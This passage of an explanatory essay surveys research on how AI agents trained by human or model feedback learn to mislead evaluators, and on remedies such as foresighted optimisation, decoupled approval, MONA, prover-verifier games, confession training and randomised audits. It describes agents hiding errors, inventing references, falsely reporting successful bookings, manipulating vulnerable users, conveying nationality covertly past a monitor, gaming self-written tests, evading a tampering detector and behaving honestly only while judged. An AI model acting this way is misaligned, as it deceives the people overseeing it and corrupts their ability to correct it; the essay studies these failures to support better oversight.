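Gauthier and colleagues ask what an agent would do if it took retraining into account. Write θ for the agent's parameters and φ for the reward model's. After the reward model trains on the outputs of an agent with parameters θ, its own parameters become φ*(θ). J(θ, φ) is the agent's average reward minus the penalty for leaving the base model. An agent that leads maximises J(θ, φ*(θ)), and the gradient of this goal, the direction in which it rises fastest, has two parts:

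∂J/∂θ + (∂J/∂φ)(dφ*/dθ)

The term ∂J/∂θ is the usual gradient, which measures how a change in the agent's outputs affects its reward while the reward model stays the same. The rest, which Gauthier and colleagues call parameter steering, measures how that change alters the reward model, and how the altered reward model affects the reward.

They show that the steering part, which standard algorithms leave out, works like a bonus on each output. The bonus is positive if training the reward model on that output would raise the scores of the agent's outputs in general, and negative if it would lower them.

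Without it, an agent moves towards outputs that the reward model overrates. Retraining may correct that error, but by then the agent has moved on to outputs that are rare in the reward model's training data, where it exploits new errors. Gauthier and colleagues call this failure alignment collapse. They argue that retraining on such outputs can even reinforce the errors that led the agent to them.

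The proposed remedy, foresighted policy optimisation, adds an approximate steering bonus to the agent's objective. Calculating the exact bonus is impractical for a large reward model, so the approximation includes only how training the reward model on an output would change that output's score. When people's judgements are accurate, this penalises outputs that the reward model overrates and favours those it underrates. Suppose the reward model scores one answer at 7 when it is worth 4, and another at 6 when it is worth 7. A standard agent chooses the first answer. If the correction removes half of each error, the scores become 5.5 and 6.5, and the agent chooses the second, better answer.

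This relaxed correction requires knowing each answer's true value. A lookahead version instead estimates the reward model's error from its last update. If retraining has just lowered the scores of answers similar to the one being scored, the reward model was probably overrating that answer.

In one simulation, the agent chose a point in a ten-dimensional space, and quality peaked at a single point. A standard agent approached the peak and then drifted away, while an agent with the relaxed correction ended close to it. But either of two simpler changes also largely eliminated the drift: making the reward model's two hidden layers eight times as wide, or training it on all past data instead of the latest 50 samples.

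The researchers also trained Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, for 500 rounds. In each round it wrote eight short answers to a question and learned to imitate the highest-scoring one. Another language model then compared the trained versions' answers to 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. The version with the relaxed correction beat the standard version on 440 questions and lost on 256, with 121 ties. The lookahead version won 242 and lost 201, with 374 ties.

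The larger gain is hard to interpret. In place of human raters, the experiment used a frozen copy of Llama-3.2-1B, which rated each answer by the probability it assigned to that answer. The relaxed correction used these ratings to choose among the eight answers, so part of its advantage may come from staying close to the original model. The judge's instructions also penalised confident falsehoods, which favours cautious answers. When asked which common vaccines permanently modify DNA, the standard version correctly replied that none do, while the version with the relaxed correction declined to answer.

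The lookahead version had no access to the ratings when choosing answers, which makes it a fairer test. It won 55% of the comparisons that weren't ties, a result that would occur by chance about 3% of the time if the two versions were equally good. Each version came from a single training run, so this is weak evidence that the method would help in general.

### Would a far-sighted agent correct itself?

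Gauthier and colleagues argue that an agent that anticipates retraining naturally corrects itself, because it avoids outputs that the reward model overrates. Armstrong and colleagues start from different assumptions and give a reason to expect the opposite, since an agent that can influence the standard it is judged by may push it towards whatever is easiest to satisfy.

Suppose an agent can support its answer with two real references, each worth 1 to the user, or with ten invented ones that are worth nothing. The reward model gives a reward of w for each reference, real or invented. w starts at 1 and is reset after each round to fit people's latest judgements. The agent's best choice depends on how far it looks ahead, whether it can change its behaviour, and whether people spot the invented references.

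| Agent | Judges | Best choice | Reward in two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Considers only the current round | Accurate | Invent references at once | 10, then 0 |
| Must behave the same way before and after retraining | Accurate | Use real references | 2, then 2 |
| Anticipates retraining and can change its behaviour | Accurate | Use real references, then invent them | 2, then 10 |
| Must behave the same way before and after retraining | Fooled | Invent references | 10, then 10 |

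In Gauthier and colleagues' model, an agent that must keep to one behaviour is the leader. It does better by being honest, because if it invents references, accurate judges score its answers 0, w falls to 0 and it earns nothing from then on.

This kind of self-correction is quite general. Suppose the reward model minimises its squared error on the agent's own outputs and can raise or lower all its scores together. After retraining, its errors on those outputs average zero, because otherwise shifting every score would fit the human judgements better. If the agent's reward always comes from a reward model that has just retrained on its current behaviour, the agent's average reward equals the average human rating of its outputs. The agent may be able to steer the reward model, but this raises its average reward only if people also rate its outputs more highly.

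The argument depends on accurate human judgements. Gauthier and colleagues assume that each output has a fixed true utility and that people's judgements reflect it. Their agent can influence which outputs people see but not what people would say about them, whereas Armstrong and colleagues' agent can influence what people say, like the child who chooses which parent to ask. If the judges can't recognise an invented reference, or change their standards under the agent's influence, foresight only helps the agent exploit them. Gauthier and colleagues themselves describe sycophancy as an optimal strategy for an agent that can steer its reward model towards overestimates.

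The agent must also receive its reward for the same behaviour that the reward model has just trained on. This condition fails if the agent can tell when retraining has ended, or if it can behave one way while people are judging and another way later. The agent can then be honest while the reward model is learning, giving up a little reward now to preserve a flaw in the model that it can exploit for more reward later. In the table, this strategy gives the agent a total reward of 12 over two rounds, compared with 10 for inventing references from the start.

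The argument about average errors doesn't apply directly to most reward models, because they train on comparisons between pairs of outputs, which leave the overall level of the scores undetermined. Gauthier and colleagues extend their formula for the steering bonus to comparisons, but the formula alone doesn't guarantee that the bonus favours better outputs.

The derivation also assumes that the reward model's error has a single bowl-shaped minimum. This assumption failed at all 81 points checked in the ten-dimensional simulation, though on average the simplified correction still pointed in nearly the same direction as the full formula. If the error has several minima, the one the reward model reaches might depend on what the agent shows it, which would give a far-sighted agent more room to steer it.

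The experiments don't settle the question because their agents aren't far-sighted. An agent that fully anticipated retraining would also value outputs that raise the scores of its *other* outputs. The simplified correction removes that incentive by counting only each output's effect on its own score. A developer can therefore penalise outputs that the reward model seems to overrate without giving the agent any reason to plan around its retraining.

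## Does the incentive to mislead survive an evaluator who expects it?

An agent that expects to be retrained has a reason to be honest only if its judges can recognise dishonest work. Several experiments show what agents learn when their judges can't recognise it.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model's booking tool returned an error that users couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model mentioned the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk them out of the trip. In another setting, users described temptations such as drugs or theft. Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to identify them from details about their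 background and encourage them, while giving everyone else sound advice. Using other language models to filter the training conversations helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

Reward models can introduce the same problem. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) measured how strongly flattery, padding and vagueness predict which answer a judge prefers. The average correlation was +0.36 for reward models and −0.12 for people, so an agent could raise its reward by doing things that people slightly dislike. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes experiments in which researchers deliberately trained a model on scores from a weaker one. The trained model's measured accuracy rose when the weaker model judged it but fell when a stronger one did.

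These judges accepted too much without question. An evaluator who expects agents to mislead could be more suspicious, but suspicion also causes problems.

### Judging work from a log

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse RLHF when people see only part of what the agent did. In their examples, an AI assistant installs software and a human compares logs of its work. Different events can produce the same log, so the human estimates how likely each explanation is and values the log at the average value of those explanations, weighted by likelihood.

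Write G for the true value of what happened and G_obs for the value the human puts on the log. Lang and colleagues define two errors:

- overestimation error = max(0, G_obs − G)
- underestimation error = max(0, G − G_obs)

If the same events always produce the same log, standard RLHF with unlimited comparisons teaches the agent to maximise the average of G_obs. The agent learns the policy, or rule for choosing actions, that looks best to the human. This policy can go wrong in two ways compared with the policy that is truly best:

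- In deceptive inflation, the agent looks better than it would under the best policy, and the human overestimates it by more on average.
- In overjustification, the agent does worse than it would under the best policy, and the human underestimates it by less on average.

Lang and colleagues consider an agent that adopts the policy that looks best to the evaluator. They prove that if this policy isn't truly best, and the best policy doesn't look best, the agent must show at least one of two failures. Either the evaluator overestimates the agent's policy more, on average, than the best policy, or the evaluator underestimates it less. The agent's policy looks better than the best policy but is actually worse, so the gap between its apparent and true value must be larger. That gap equals average overestimation minus average underestimation, so a larger gap requires more overestimation or less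 underestimation.

Making humans better informed can count as a failure if it takes too much time from other work. Lang and colleagues give the example of a student who spends all of a weekly hour with an adviser on last week's work. The adviser learns more about that work, but they have no time left to plan what comes next.

### Too little suspicion and too much

In the first installation example, the agent installs graphics drivers, which is worth 1. It can then try to install CUDA, a software package that needs those drivers. Success adds 10 and failure subtracts 5. The agent can also run the installation with a command that suppresses error messages. The human dislikes hidden failures, so a hidden failure subtracts another r, which is set to 1 here.

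If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the agent may have stopped after the drivers, which is worth 1, or hidden a failure, which is worth −5. The human's suspicion is the probability they assign to a hidden failure. At 50% suspicion, the human values a log that doesn't mention CUDA at −2 and a log that shows the failure at −4. The agent therefore gains 2 points of apparent value each time it hides a failure.

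| Chance that CUDA installs | Agent's choice | True value | Apparent value at 50% suspicion | Apparent value at 90% suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Install openly | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 50% | Install and hide errors | 3.0 | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| 50% | Stop after the drivers | 1.0 | −2.0 | −4.4 |
| 10% | Install openly | −2.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| 10% | Install and hide errors | −3.4 | −0.7 | −2.9 |
| 10% | Stop after the drivers | 1.0 | −2.0 | −4.4 |

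When CUDA installs successfully half the time, the agent should install it without hiding errors. At 50% suspicion, the agent hides them instead, which lowers the true value to the human by 0.5 but makes the agent look better by 1. This is an example of deceptive inflation. Hiding errors no longer benefits the agent once suspicion exceeds 5/(5 + r), where r measures how much the human dislikes hidden failures. The threshold is about 83% here, where r is 1, and falls to 50% when r is 5.

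When CUDA installs only one time in ten, the agent should stop after the drivers, but no level of suspicion makes it do so. Trying and hiding the errors always looks better than stopping, because a hidden failure leaves the same log as stopping and a success looks much better. Above 83% suspicion, the agent switches to installing openly. The installation will probably fail, for a value of −4, but doing it openly proves that the agent isn't hiding a failure. This is overjustification, because the agent gives up 3.5 in true value to avoid unfair suspicion.

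The second example concerns trust. After installing Python, the agent can try to install NumPy, a package for numerical work. Compared with installing Python alone, success is worth 5 and failure −1. By default, the log shows errors but not successes. A verbose setting shows both, but the human dislikes the longer log, which lowers the value of a success by 1. When NumPy doesn't appear in the log, the human's trust is the probability they assign to the agent having installed it under the default setting. The table shows values when half of all attempts to install NumPy succeed.

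| Agent's choice | True value | Apparent value at 10% trust | Apparent value at 90% trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install with the default log | 2.0 | −0.25 | 1.75 |
| Install with the verbose log | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Skip NumPy | 0 | 0.5 | 4.5 |

When the human's trust is below 30%, the agent accepts the penalty for a verbose log to prove that it succeeded. Above 30%, it skips NumPy and lets the human assume that the installation worked. It never makes the right choice, which is to install NumPy quietly, because skipping it leaves the same log as a quiet success without the risk of a visible failure.

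The definitions fit this case awkwardly. At 90% trust, skipping NumPy counts as both deceptive inflation and overjustification, even though the agent has justified nothing. It counts as overjustification because the human no longer underestimates quiet successes, but this is only because there are no quiet successes left.

Lang and colleagues checked these predictions by training small simulated agents on the choices of a simulated human. In the CUDA example, the agents switched behaviour exactly where the theory predicted, and in the NumPy example they did so with four exceptions.

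Lang and colleagues also gave the training algorithm the human's beliefs on seeing each log. The agent then made the right choice in both NumPy cases. In the CUDA example with even odds and 50% suspicion, it still hid errors. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the human's choices can't show how much each kind of success is worth. The algorithm might therefore overvalue successes with errors suppressed. With 10% odds and 90% suspicion, the agent correctly stopped after installing the drivers, but Lang and colleagues attribute this to luck.

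### Anticipating deception and committing against it

The human in these examples expects deception but doesn't commit to a rule. Their suspicion stays fixed during training, but they didn't choose it to influence the agent. They score each log at what they think it is worth.

In an appendix, Lang and colleagues consider a human who knows the agent's exact policy, understands the environment and reasons perfectly. If the agent always hides failures, this human knows what a silent log means and values it at −5. The human may still misjudge particular logs, but these errors average zero under every policy. The policy that looks best is therefore the best one, and the agent gains nothing by misleading the human.

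This human doesn't commit either, but is a perfectly informed follower who responds to whatever policy the agent adopts. Lang and colleagues call these assumptions unrealistic. The human would need to know what the agent would do in every situation, and could then work out the agent's average performance without reading any logs.

A weaker assumption is that the human is right about the policy the agent settles on, while the agent treats the scores as given. This is a fixed point, which Lang and colleagues' numbers can illustrate. When CUDA rarely installs successfully, the agent never prefers to stop, so a silent log can only mean a hidden failure. A human who works this out would value silence at −5. Hiding failures then no longer benefits the agent, so it installs openly. The human isn't deceived, but the agent keeps attempting installations that will probably fail.

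An evaluator who commits to scores in advance could do better. Suppose the evaluator announces a score of 1 for a log that doesn't mention CUDA, 0 for a successful installation and −4 for a visible failure. Stopping then earns 1, hiding errors earns 0.9 on average and installing openly earns −3.6 on average, so the agent stops.

| Evaluator, when CUDA installs 10% of the time | Agent's choice | True value |
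|---|---|---|
| Has a fixed suspicion of 50% | Install and hide errors | −3.4 |
| Has a correct belief about the policy the agent settles on | Install openly | −2.5 |
| Knows and responds to any policy | Stop | 1 |
| Commits to scoring success below silence | Stop | 1 |

The committed human has to promise to score a working installation lower than a log that doesn't mention CUDA, even though the installation's true value is 11. If such an installation appeared, they would want to break the promise.

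They also need to know the odds of success. Suppose CUDA installs half the time on some computers and one time in ten on others, and the logs don't show which is which. No rule based on the logs alone can produce the right choice on both. To stop the agent from trying to install CUDA at one-in-ten odds, the rule must score success no higher than silence. To stop it from hiding errors at even odds, the rule must score visible failure above silence. But any such rule that makes installing with errors visible worthwhile at even odds makes it even more worthwhile at one-in-ten odds, where failures are more common.

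Lang and colleagues give another example in which no way of choosing between pieces of evidence leads to the best policy. The best action usually leaves one piece of evidence but occasionally ends in a visibly different outcome, while a worse action always leaves that same piece of evidence. An agent trying to produce that evidence will choose the worse action, and an agent trying to avoid it will choose neither action.

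When no way of scoring the evidence works, developers have to change what the evaluator sees or which consequences the agent learns from, as several training methods do. As with committed scoring rules, how much accuracy these methods lose depends on whether we compare them with a world without gaming or with the highest measured score.

### Asking about actions the agent didn't take

An early method separates the action an agent takes from the action it gets feedback on. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) have the agent draw two actions independently from its policy. The agent takes one and asks the evaluator about the other. The evaluator's approval reflects the long-term value of the action it was asked about, and training adjusts only how often the agent chooses that action.

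Suppose honest work deserves a score of 1, while pressing a button deserves 0 but adds 10 to the agent's next score. An ordinary agent learns to press the button because doing so earns 10. A decoupled agent that presses the button half the time gets an average bonus of 5 whichever action it asks about. Its scores average 6 for work and 5 for pressing the button, so it learns to work.

Uesato and colleagues prove that this holds whenever tampering adds the same amount to the feedback on every action. It would fail if the agent could selectively inflate the scores for tampering actions.

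They tested the method in a simulated 3D world where agents collected apples. The feedback was stored as the distance between two blocks, which agents could push. An episode counted as tampering if the stored value was ever off by more than 10. These are the results for standard training and for agents trained with policy gradients, a method that directly adjusts the probability of each action. The final row shows an ideal agent whose feedback didn't pass through the blocks.

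| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Feedback the agent can't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Decoupled approval earned about 7% less reward than the ideal agent, while standard training earned over 90% less. Most of the improvement came from using approval, whether or not it was decoupled. Each result averages two training runs, and the true reward varied by up to 1 between runs, so the difference between 13.4 and 13.7 means little. In versions based on Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, decoupling made more difference, raising the true reward from 9.5 to 11.9 and cutting tampering from 26% to 12% of episodes.

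These figures probably understate the loss with human evaluators. The approval scores came from a network that had learned from the true rewards, and people would make more mistakes.

The detector is a clear example of a naive rule failing. In advance tests, it caught every episode of tampering by an agent that hadn't trained against it. But an agent that did train against it learned to move each block a little at a time, and tampered without triggering the detector in 46% of episodes.

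### Approving a plan before seeing its results

Ordinary reinforcement learning reinforces an action according to all the reward that follows it. *MONA* (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval; Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) counts only the reward for the action itself, which includes an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The agent can still learn long plans, but only if each step looks useful to the overseer in advance.

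In one test, an agent gets a reward of 1 for each box it pushes into a hole, and the episode ends when a camera detects a box going in. An ordinary agent learns to block the camera's view first so that it can push in two boxes. Blocking the camera brings no immediate reward, so a MONA agent has no reason to do it unless the overseer approves.

In another test, a language model summarised each loan application, then decided on it from the summary alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. The researchers built the data so that the correct decision matched the applicant's finances 70% of the time and their nationality every time. A model that ignored nationality could therefore be right at most about 70% of the time.

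The ordinary agent scored above this limit without triggering the monitor. When the researchers changed only an applicant's nationality, from Welsh to English, the summary described the same finances in more doubtful terms. The MONA agent scored close to the limit, and changing the nationality didn't affect its decisions.

MONA could lower measured accuracy here by as much as 30 percentage points, but the evaluator didn't want any of the accuracy that was lost. In a third experiment, a model wrote its own tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary training, the model wrote easy tests and earned high measured rewards. With MONA, it earned lower measured rewards but wrote better code, according to separate, more thorough tests.

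The loan result doesn't show that the monitor caused the concealment. In one run, a sign error in the monitor rewarded the model for mentioning nationality. The ordinary agent still conveyed nationality covertly, probably because the model already tended not to mention it.

MONA requires a commitment that resembles the one in Frankel and Kartik's model. The overseer must ignore what happened after the agent acted, even though results are often the best evidence of whether a plan was good. Farquhar and colleagues tested removing this restriction by having a frozen model make a loan decision from each summary and using the result as the approval score. The agent learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries, and the frozen model's decisions came to depend on it.

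The main drawback is that the agent won't learn good plans that the overseer can't recognise. Farquhar and colleagues mention a move by the Go program AlphaGo that top players first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. They don't estimate how much performance MONA would lose this way, and they advised against using it on the systems of early 2025, whose mistakes developers could usually still detect and fix.

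MONA also doesn't prevent gaming that takes only one step. The agent can still flatter the overseer, or write code that recognises the tests and returns the expected answers. Farquhar and colleagues recommend making each step small enough for the overseer to judge accurately. This makes single-step gaming easier to catch but gives the agent less freedom to find good plans by itself.

### Making work easy to check

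Another approach rewards work that a weaker evaluator can check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a large language model, the prover, to solve school maths problems, and a much smaller model, the verifier, checked its solutions. They rewarded the prover for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in its "helpful" role and incorrect ones in its "sneaky" role.

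In theory, the verifier is the Stackelberg leader, so it has to choose a rule for accepting solutions that accounts for the sneaky prover's search for a wrong solution that passes. Kirchner and colleagues prove that if the prover can produce any possible solution, the game is in a verifier-led equilibrium if and only if the verifier accepts the helpful prover's solutions, which are all correct, and rejects every incorrect one.

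In practice, each round trained a new verifier on solutions from earlier rounds, then kept it fixed while training the prover against it. Because the verifier had been trained only on past attacks, it was prepared for new ones only to the extent that they resembled the old ones.

A model trained only to get correct answers was the most accurate, but its solutions became hard to follow, and people who had 45 seconds to check each one became slower and less accurate. The model trained to be checkable was about as easy to check as the starting model and substantially more accurate, but less accurate than the model trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax.

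The results depended on the verifier's size. A verifier with a thousandth of the prover's computing power improved from round to round, though attackers could still exploit it until the fourth round. After the first round, no attack succeeded within 8,000 training steps against a verifier ten times that size. Training became unstable with a verifier a tenth the size of the first. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust, perhaps because the sneaky prover could easily predict its mistakes.

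The method also needs correct answers during training, because the reward for each role depends on whether the solution is right, so it doesn't yet cover work that nobody can grade. The tests with people suggest that making solutions easier for a small model to check can also make them easier for humans to check, though only for short maths problems under a strict time limit.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, try to avoid the tax by dividing the work between two models. They first train a solver only for correctness, then train a translator to rewrite the solver's solution in a form the verifier can check, while keeping the same answer. This resembles Holmström's advice to give tasks that need different incentives to different people. If the translator is faithful, its answers are as accurate as the solver's. But an evaluator who accepts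 only checked work could still reject correct answers that the translator can't make checkable.

### Paying for admissions

OpenAI's confession training instead rewards the model's main answer and its honesty about that answer separately. After giving its main answer, the model writes a report on whether it followed its instructions and took shortcuts. A separate reward model scores only how honest and complete the report is. OpenAI says this score never affects the reward for the main answer, so an admission can't lower that reward. Barak, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI compare this to an anonymous tip line where the model can turn itself in, collect a reward and keep whatever it gained by misbehaving.

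A made-up example shows why the separation matters. Suppose a shortcut earns 1 for the main answer and an honest attempt earns 0.6. An accurate confession earns 0.5, while a false denial averages 0.2 because the judge often catches it.

| Agent's choice | Total reward if admissions don't affect the main reward | Total reward if an admission cancels the main reward |
|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt, accurate report | 1.1 | 1.1 |
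| Shortcut, then admit it | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Shortcut, then deny it | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The agent takes the shortcut whether or not the developer punishes admissions. If the developer commits not to punish them, the agent admits the shortcut instead of denying it. This gives the developer accurate information but doesn't remove the reason to take shortcuts. OpenAI likewise describes confessions as a way to reveal bad behaviour, not to prevent it.

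OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. Because this is a share of all cases, not just violations, the model would have left 22% of its violations unconfessed if it had broken its instructions in 20% of cases, for example. Most failures to confess seemed to come from confusion rather than an attempt to deceive.

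In the experiment with a weak judge, the same model scored both the main answers and the confessions. The main answers became less accurate as the model being trained learned to exploit the judge, but it eventually confessed to nearly all its violations. Admitting a shortcut was evidently an easier way to earn the confession reward from that judge than inventing a convincing denial.

That advantage may not last. A comment in the LessWrong discussion *Being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance* argues that a false report of no problems can be as hard to check as the main answer. Confessions help while models are bad at predicting which lies will succeed. In the made-up example, if the judge can't tell false denials from accurate reports, a denial also earns 0.5, and the agent gains nothing by admitting the shortcut.

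OpenAI compared its model with one trained the same way without confessions, but its announcement gives no figure for any loss of quality in the main answers. Quality could fall even with separate rewards, because one network produces both outputs and training it on confessions could change its answers too.

Developers will also want to use what an agent confesses to close the loophole, and the agent then loses the reward it would have kept earning by exploiting it. An agent that considers only the current answer has no reason to avoid this loss, but one that anticipates retraining may earn more by keeping the loophole secret.

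## Can people hold to a feedback rule?

A developer who promises not to punish confessions has to resist using useful information, and so does an evaluator who scores a working installation below a silent log. Even without that temptation, someone has to apply the rule the same way each time. In RLHF, people make the judgements, and experiments suggest that they tend to change their standard as the agent changes.

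### How raters shift their standard

In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing any green ones. After each step, the worker moved a slider between −50 and 50, with negative values for punishment and positive values for praise or treats.

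The researchers told each worker that the dog was already bad, alright or good at the task, and the dog behaved that way for two rounds. Bad dogs walked straight across the green squares, alright dogs took a detour, and good dogs took the shortest permitted route. In the third round, every dog took the detour. These are the scores workers gave for the first step of that round.

| Dog's earlier behaviour | Mean score | Median score |
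|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

A typical worker rewarded a step if the dog had been bad before, and punished the same step otherwise. The difference between the alright and good groups could be due to chance, but the bad group clearly differed from both.

MacGlashan and colleagues suggest that people score an action by its advantage, the value of the action minus the value of what the learner usually does. An action worth 5 then scores 3 if the learner's usual behaviour is worth 2, and −3 if it is worth 8. The experiment's results only partly fit this. Repeating alright behaviour has an advantage of zero, yet workers punished the dog that did this more than any other, perhaps because it wasn't improving.

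A shifting standard can be good teaching because it always points the learner towards something better, but it does harm when the training method assumes a fixed standard. MacGlashan and colleagues trained a small robot with their own method, which treats feedback as advantage, and it learned five behaviours in under two minutes each. They also tried TAMER, an older method that treats each score as an example of a fixed reward. After many quick rewards for staying near a ball, one smaller reward for staying lowered the robot's estimate of what staying was worth, and it drove away. One of the researchers did the training, so this is a demonstration, not a controlled comparison.

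Comparisons avoid part of this problem. If a rater subtracts the same baseline from the values of two clips, the baseline cancels out, so a clip worth 5 ranks above a clip worth 4 whatever the agent usually does. But raters may also disagree about what each clip is worth, depending on what they think the agent can do.

*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) tested this with videos from a driving simulator. In each of 15 pairs, both cars drove legally along the same path, but one saved time in a way that would be dangerous if the car made a mistake. Beforehand, one group watched the car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no such video.

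The researchers collected data from 259 people, dropped those who failed quality checks, and analysed 46 per group. People who had seen the crash preferred the cautious car more than people who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small. When people from these two groups were paired at random, the one who had seen the crash was more cautious than the other more often than the reverse, by 31 percentage points. People who saw no video didn't differ reliably from either group. The analysis used only answers that people gave with extremely high confidence, so the effect on ordinary, less certain ratings could be different.

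Raters may be right to take ability into account. A shortcut along a cliff is the better route for a car that never slips, but a terrible one for a car that does. Dandekar and colleagues simulated this with artificial raters in a small grid with cliffs. An agent with perfect control earned 7.92 on average when the raters correctly assumed perfect control, and 3.47 when they assumed it moved at random half the time. An agent that did move at random half the time scored −7.36 when the raters assumed this, and −8.45 when they assumed perfect control. But when 10% of moves were random, raters that assumed perfect control produced a better agent than raters that assumed the correct rate.

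They also prove a limit on the damage in a simplified setting where raters make no random errors and the agent obeys every preference. If a rater misjudges the long-run value of one action by δ, the agent loses at most δ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. For example, if γ is 0.9 and the rater is off by 0.5, the agent loses at most 5.

Dandekar and colleagues advise showing raters representative samples of the agent's current behaviour. This should make the raters' judgements more accurate, but it also gives the agent some influence over those judgements. For example, an agent that drives clumsily in the samples will get feedback suited to a clumsy driver. Dandekar and colleagues warn about developers who pick misleading samples, and an agent that could recognise when it was producing a sample might mislead raters in the same way.

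Neither experiment asked people to keep to a fixed standard, so raters with instructions and practice might do better.

### When checking stops paying

Raters also have to keep checking. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models this with a solver that answers questions and an auditor that decides whether to check each answer. The solver gains from misbehaving, for example by giving a persuasive wrong answer, but loses reward if an audit catches it. The auditor gains reward for each catch and loses some for every audit, with an extra false-alarm penalty when the answer was fine.

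Suppose the solver gains 0.2 by misbehaving and loses 1 if an audit catches it. The auditor gains 1 for a catch, loses 0.2 per audit and loses a further 0.6 for a false alarm. If the auditor checks more than 20% of answers, the solver's expected penalty for misbehaving is larger than its gain, so it always behaves. But then the auditor loses 0.8 on every audit and catches nothing, so it stops auditing. The solver then misbehaves, and auditing becomes worthwhile again.

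The two sides are in balance only when neither gains by changing:

- audit rate = gain from misbehaving / reward gap = 0.2/1 = 20%
- share of good behaviour = (catch reward − audit cost) / (catch reward + false-alarm cost) = 0.8/1.6 = 50%

In a toy example, Agarwal and colleagues value outcomes for the developer at 1 for a good answer nobody checks, −0.3 for a needless audit, 0.5 for a caught error and −1 for a missed one. With these values, an evaluator who commits to auditing 21% of answers gets good behaviour every time.

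| Audit policy | Solver behaves | Auditor's average payoff | Developer's average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No commitment, 20% audited | Half the time | 0 | 0.02 |
| Commitment to 21% | Always | −0.17 | 0.73 |
| Commitment to 19% | Never | 0.15 | −0.72 |
| Promise of 21%, then no audits | Always, until it adapts | 0 | 1.00 |

After a period of good behaviour, both the auditor and the developer would do better in the short run by dropping the audits. Frankel and Kartik's model has the same temptation to break the rule, but here breaking it looks like ordinary good management, because the audits cost money and keep finding nothing.

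Who makes the commitment also matters. Von Stengel and Zamir (2004), in *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies*, show that a leader who can commit to a random strategy, such as an audit rate, does at least as well as in any equilibrium where both sides move at once. That is true of the auditor here, but its best rate is just under 20%, because it is rewarded for catches and so needs the solver to keep misbehaving. The developer therefore has to set the rate or reward the auditor for something other than catches.

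Harsher penalties don't solve this. If the reward gap doubles to 2, the balancing audit rate falls to 10% and the solver still misbehaves half the time. Raising the auditor's reward for a catch to 4 does help, because the solver then behaves 83% of the time. But Agarwal and colleagues point out that two learning models won't generally settle at the balance point, even if someone chooses rewards that make it a good outcome.

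Their remedy is to keep changing the rewards. A controller picks one of eight reward tables, holds it fixed while the solver and auditor models train, measures how well the pair does by the developer's values, and then picks again. In their experiment, the solver was a 7-billion-parameter language model that either wrote code for a programming problem or abstained. The auditor could respond with a test it predicted the code would fail.

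Over 80 rounds, the share of problems the solver answered wrongly fell from 62% to 29%, partly because the solver abstained more often. The share ended between 60% and 62% when the solver was trained alone or with either of two fixed reward tables. On a separate benchmark, the solver was wrong on 57% of problems, versus 84% for one of the fixed-reward versions, but it also solved fewer problems and scored below the untrained model on the developer's values. Each version came from a single training run.

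The experiment compares changing rewards with fixed rewards. The auditor could stop auditing in both cases, so a committed audit rate might have done as well or better. Agarwal and colleagues propose something close to a committed rate in an appendix. A judge reviews every answer the auditor flags and a random share of the others, chosen after the answer and the flag are final. Some of the solver's answers are therefore reviewed even if the auditor flags nothing.

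With a gain of 0.2, a gap of 1 and a perfect judge, that random share has to exceed 20% if the auditor never flags anything. If the judge catches only 80% of bad answers and wrongly marks 10% of good ones as bad, the requirement rises to about 29%. A larger penalty lowers the requirement. With a gap of 5 and a perfect judge, reviewing just over 4% is enough. Penalties are useful here because the review rate doesn't fall in response to them.

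In *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan assume that human raters may save effort or report dishonestly. They propose paying raters based on how much they agree with each other, and still hope to prove the scheme's properties.

### Making a rule hard to break

Random review works partly because software makes the draw, so nobody has to decide each time whether another check is worthwhile. Other devices also take decisions away from people when they would be tempted to break the rule.

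A written rubric settles some questions before raters see the work. They can apply "every reference exists" in much the same way all year, but for "the answer is helpful" they have to choose a standard each time. A rubric makes judgements more consistent, but it can still be a naive rule.

A frozen reward model is even steadier, because it gives the same output the same score even after its raters' views change. But it also keeps the raters' old standard. If they were judging a clumsy early agent, the model may go on rewarding the equivalent of the dog's detour long after they would have started to punish it. Freezing the model also doesn't bind the developer, who can retrain it at any time.

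Developers can also promise not to train on a model's visible reasoning, the text it writes while working towards an answer, so that training doesn't reward the model for hiding its plans there. This promise is hard to keep because the reasoning may show the behaviour the developer wants to penalise. A software error could also break it by passing the reasoning to the grader.

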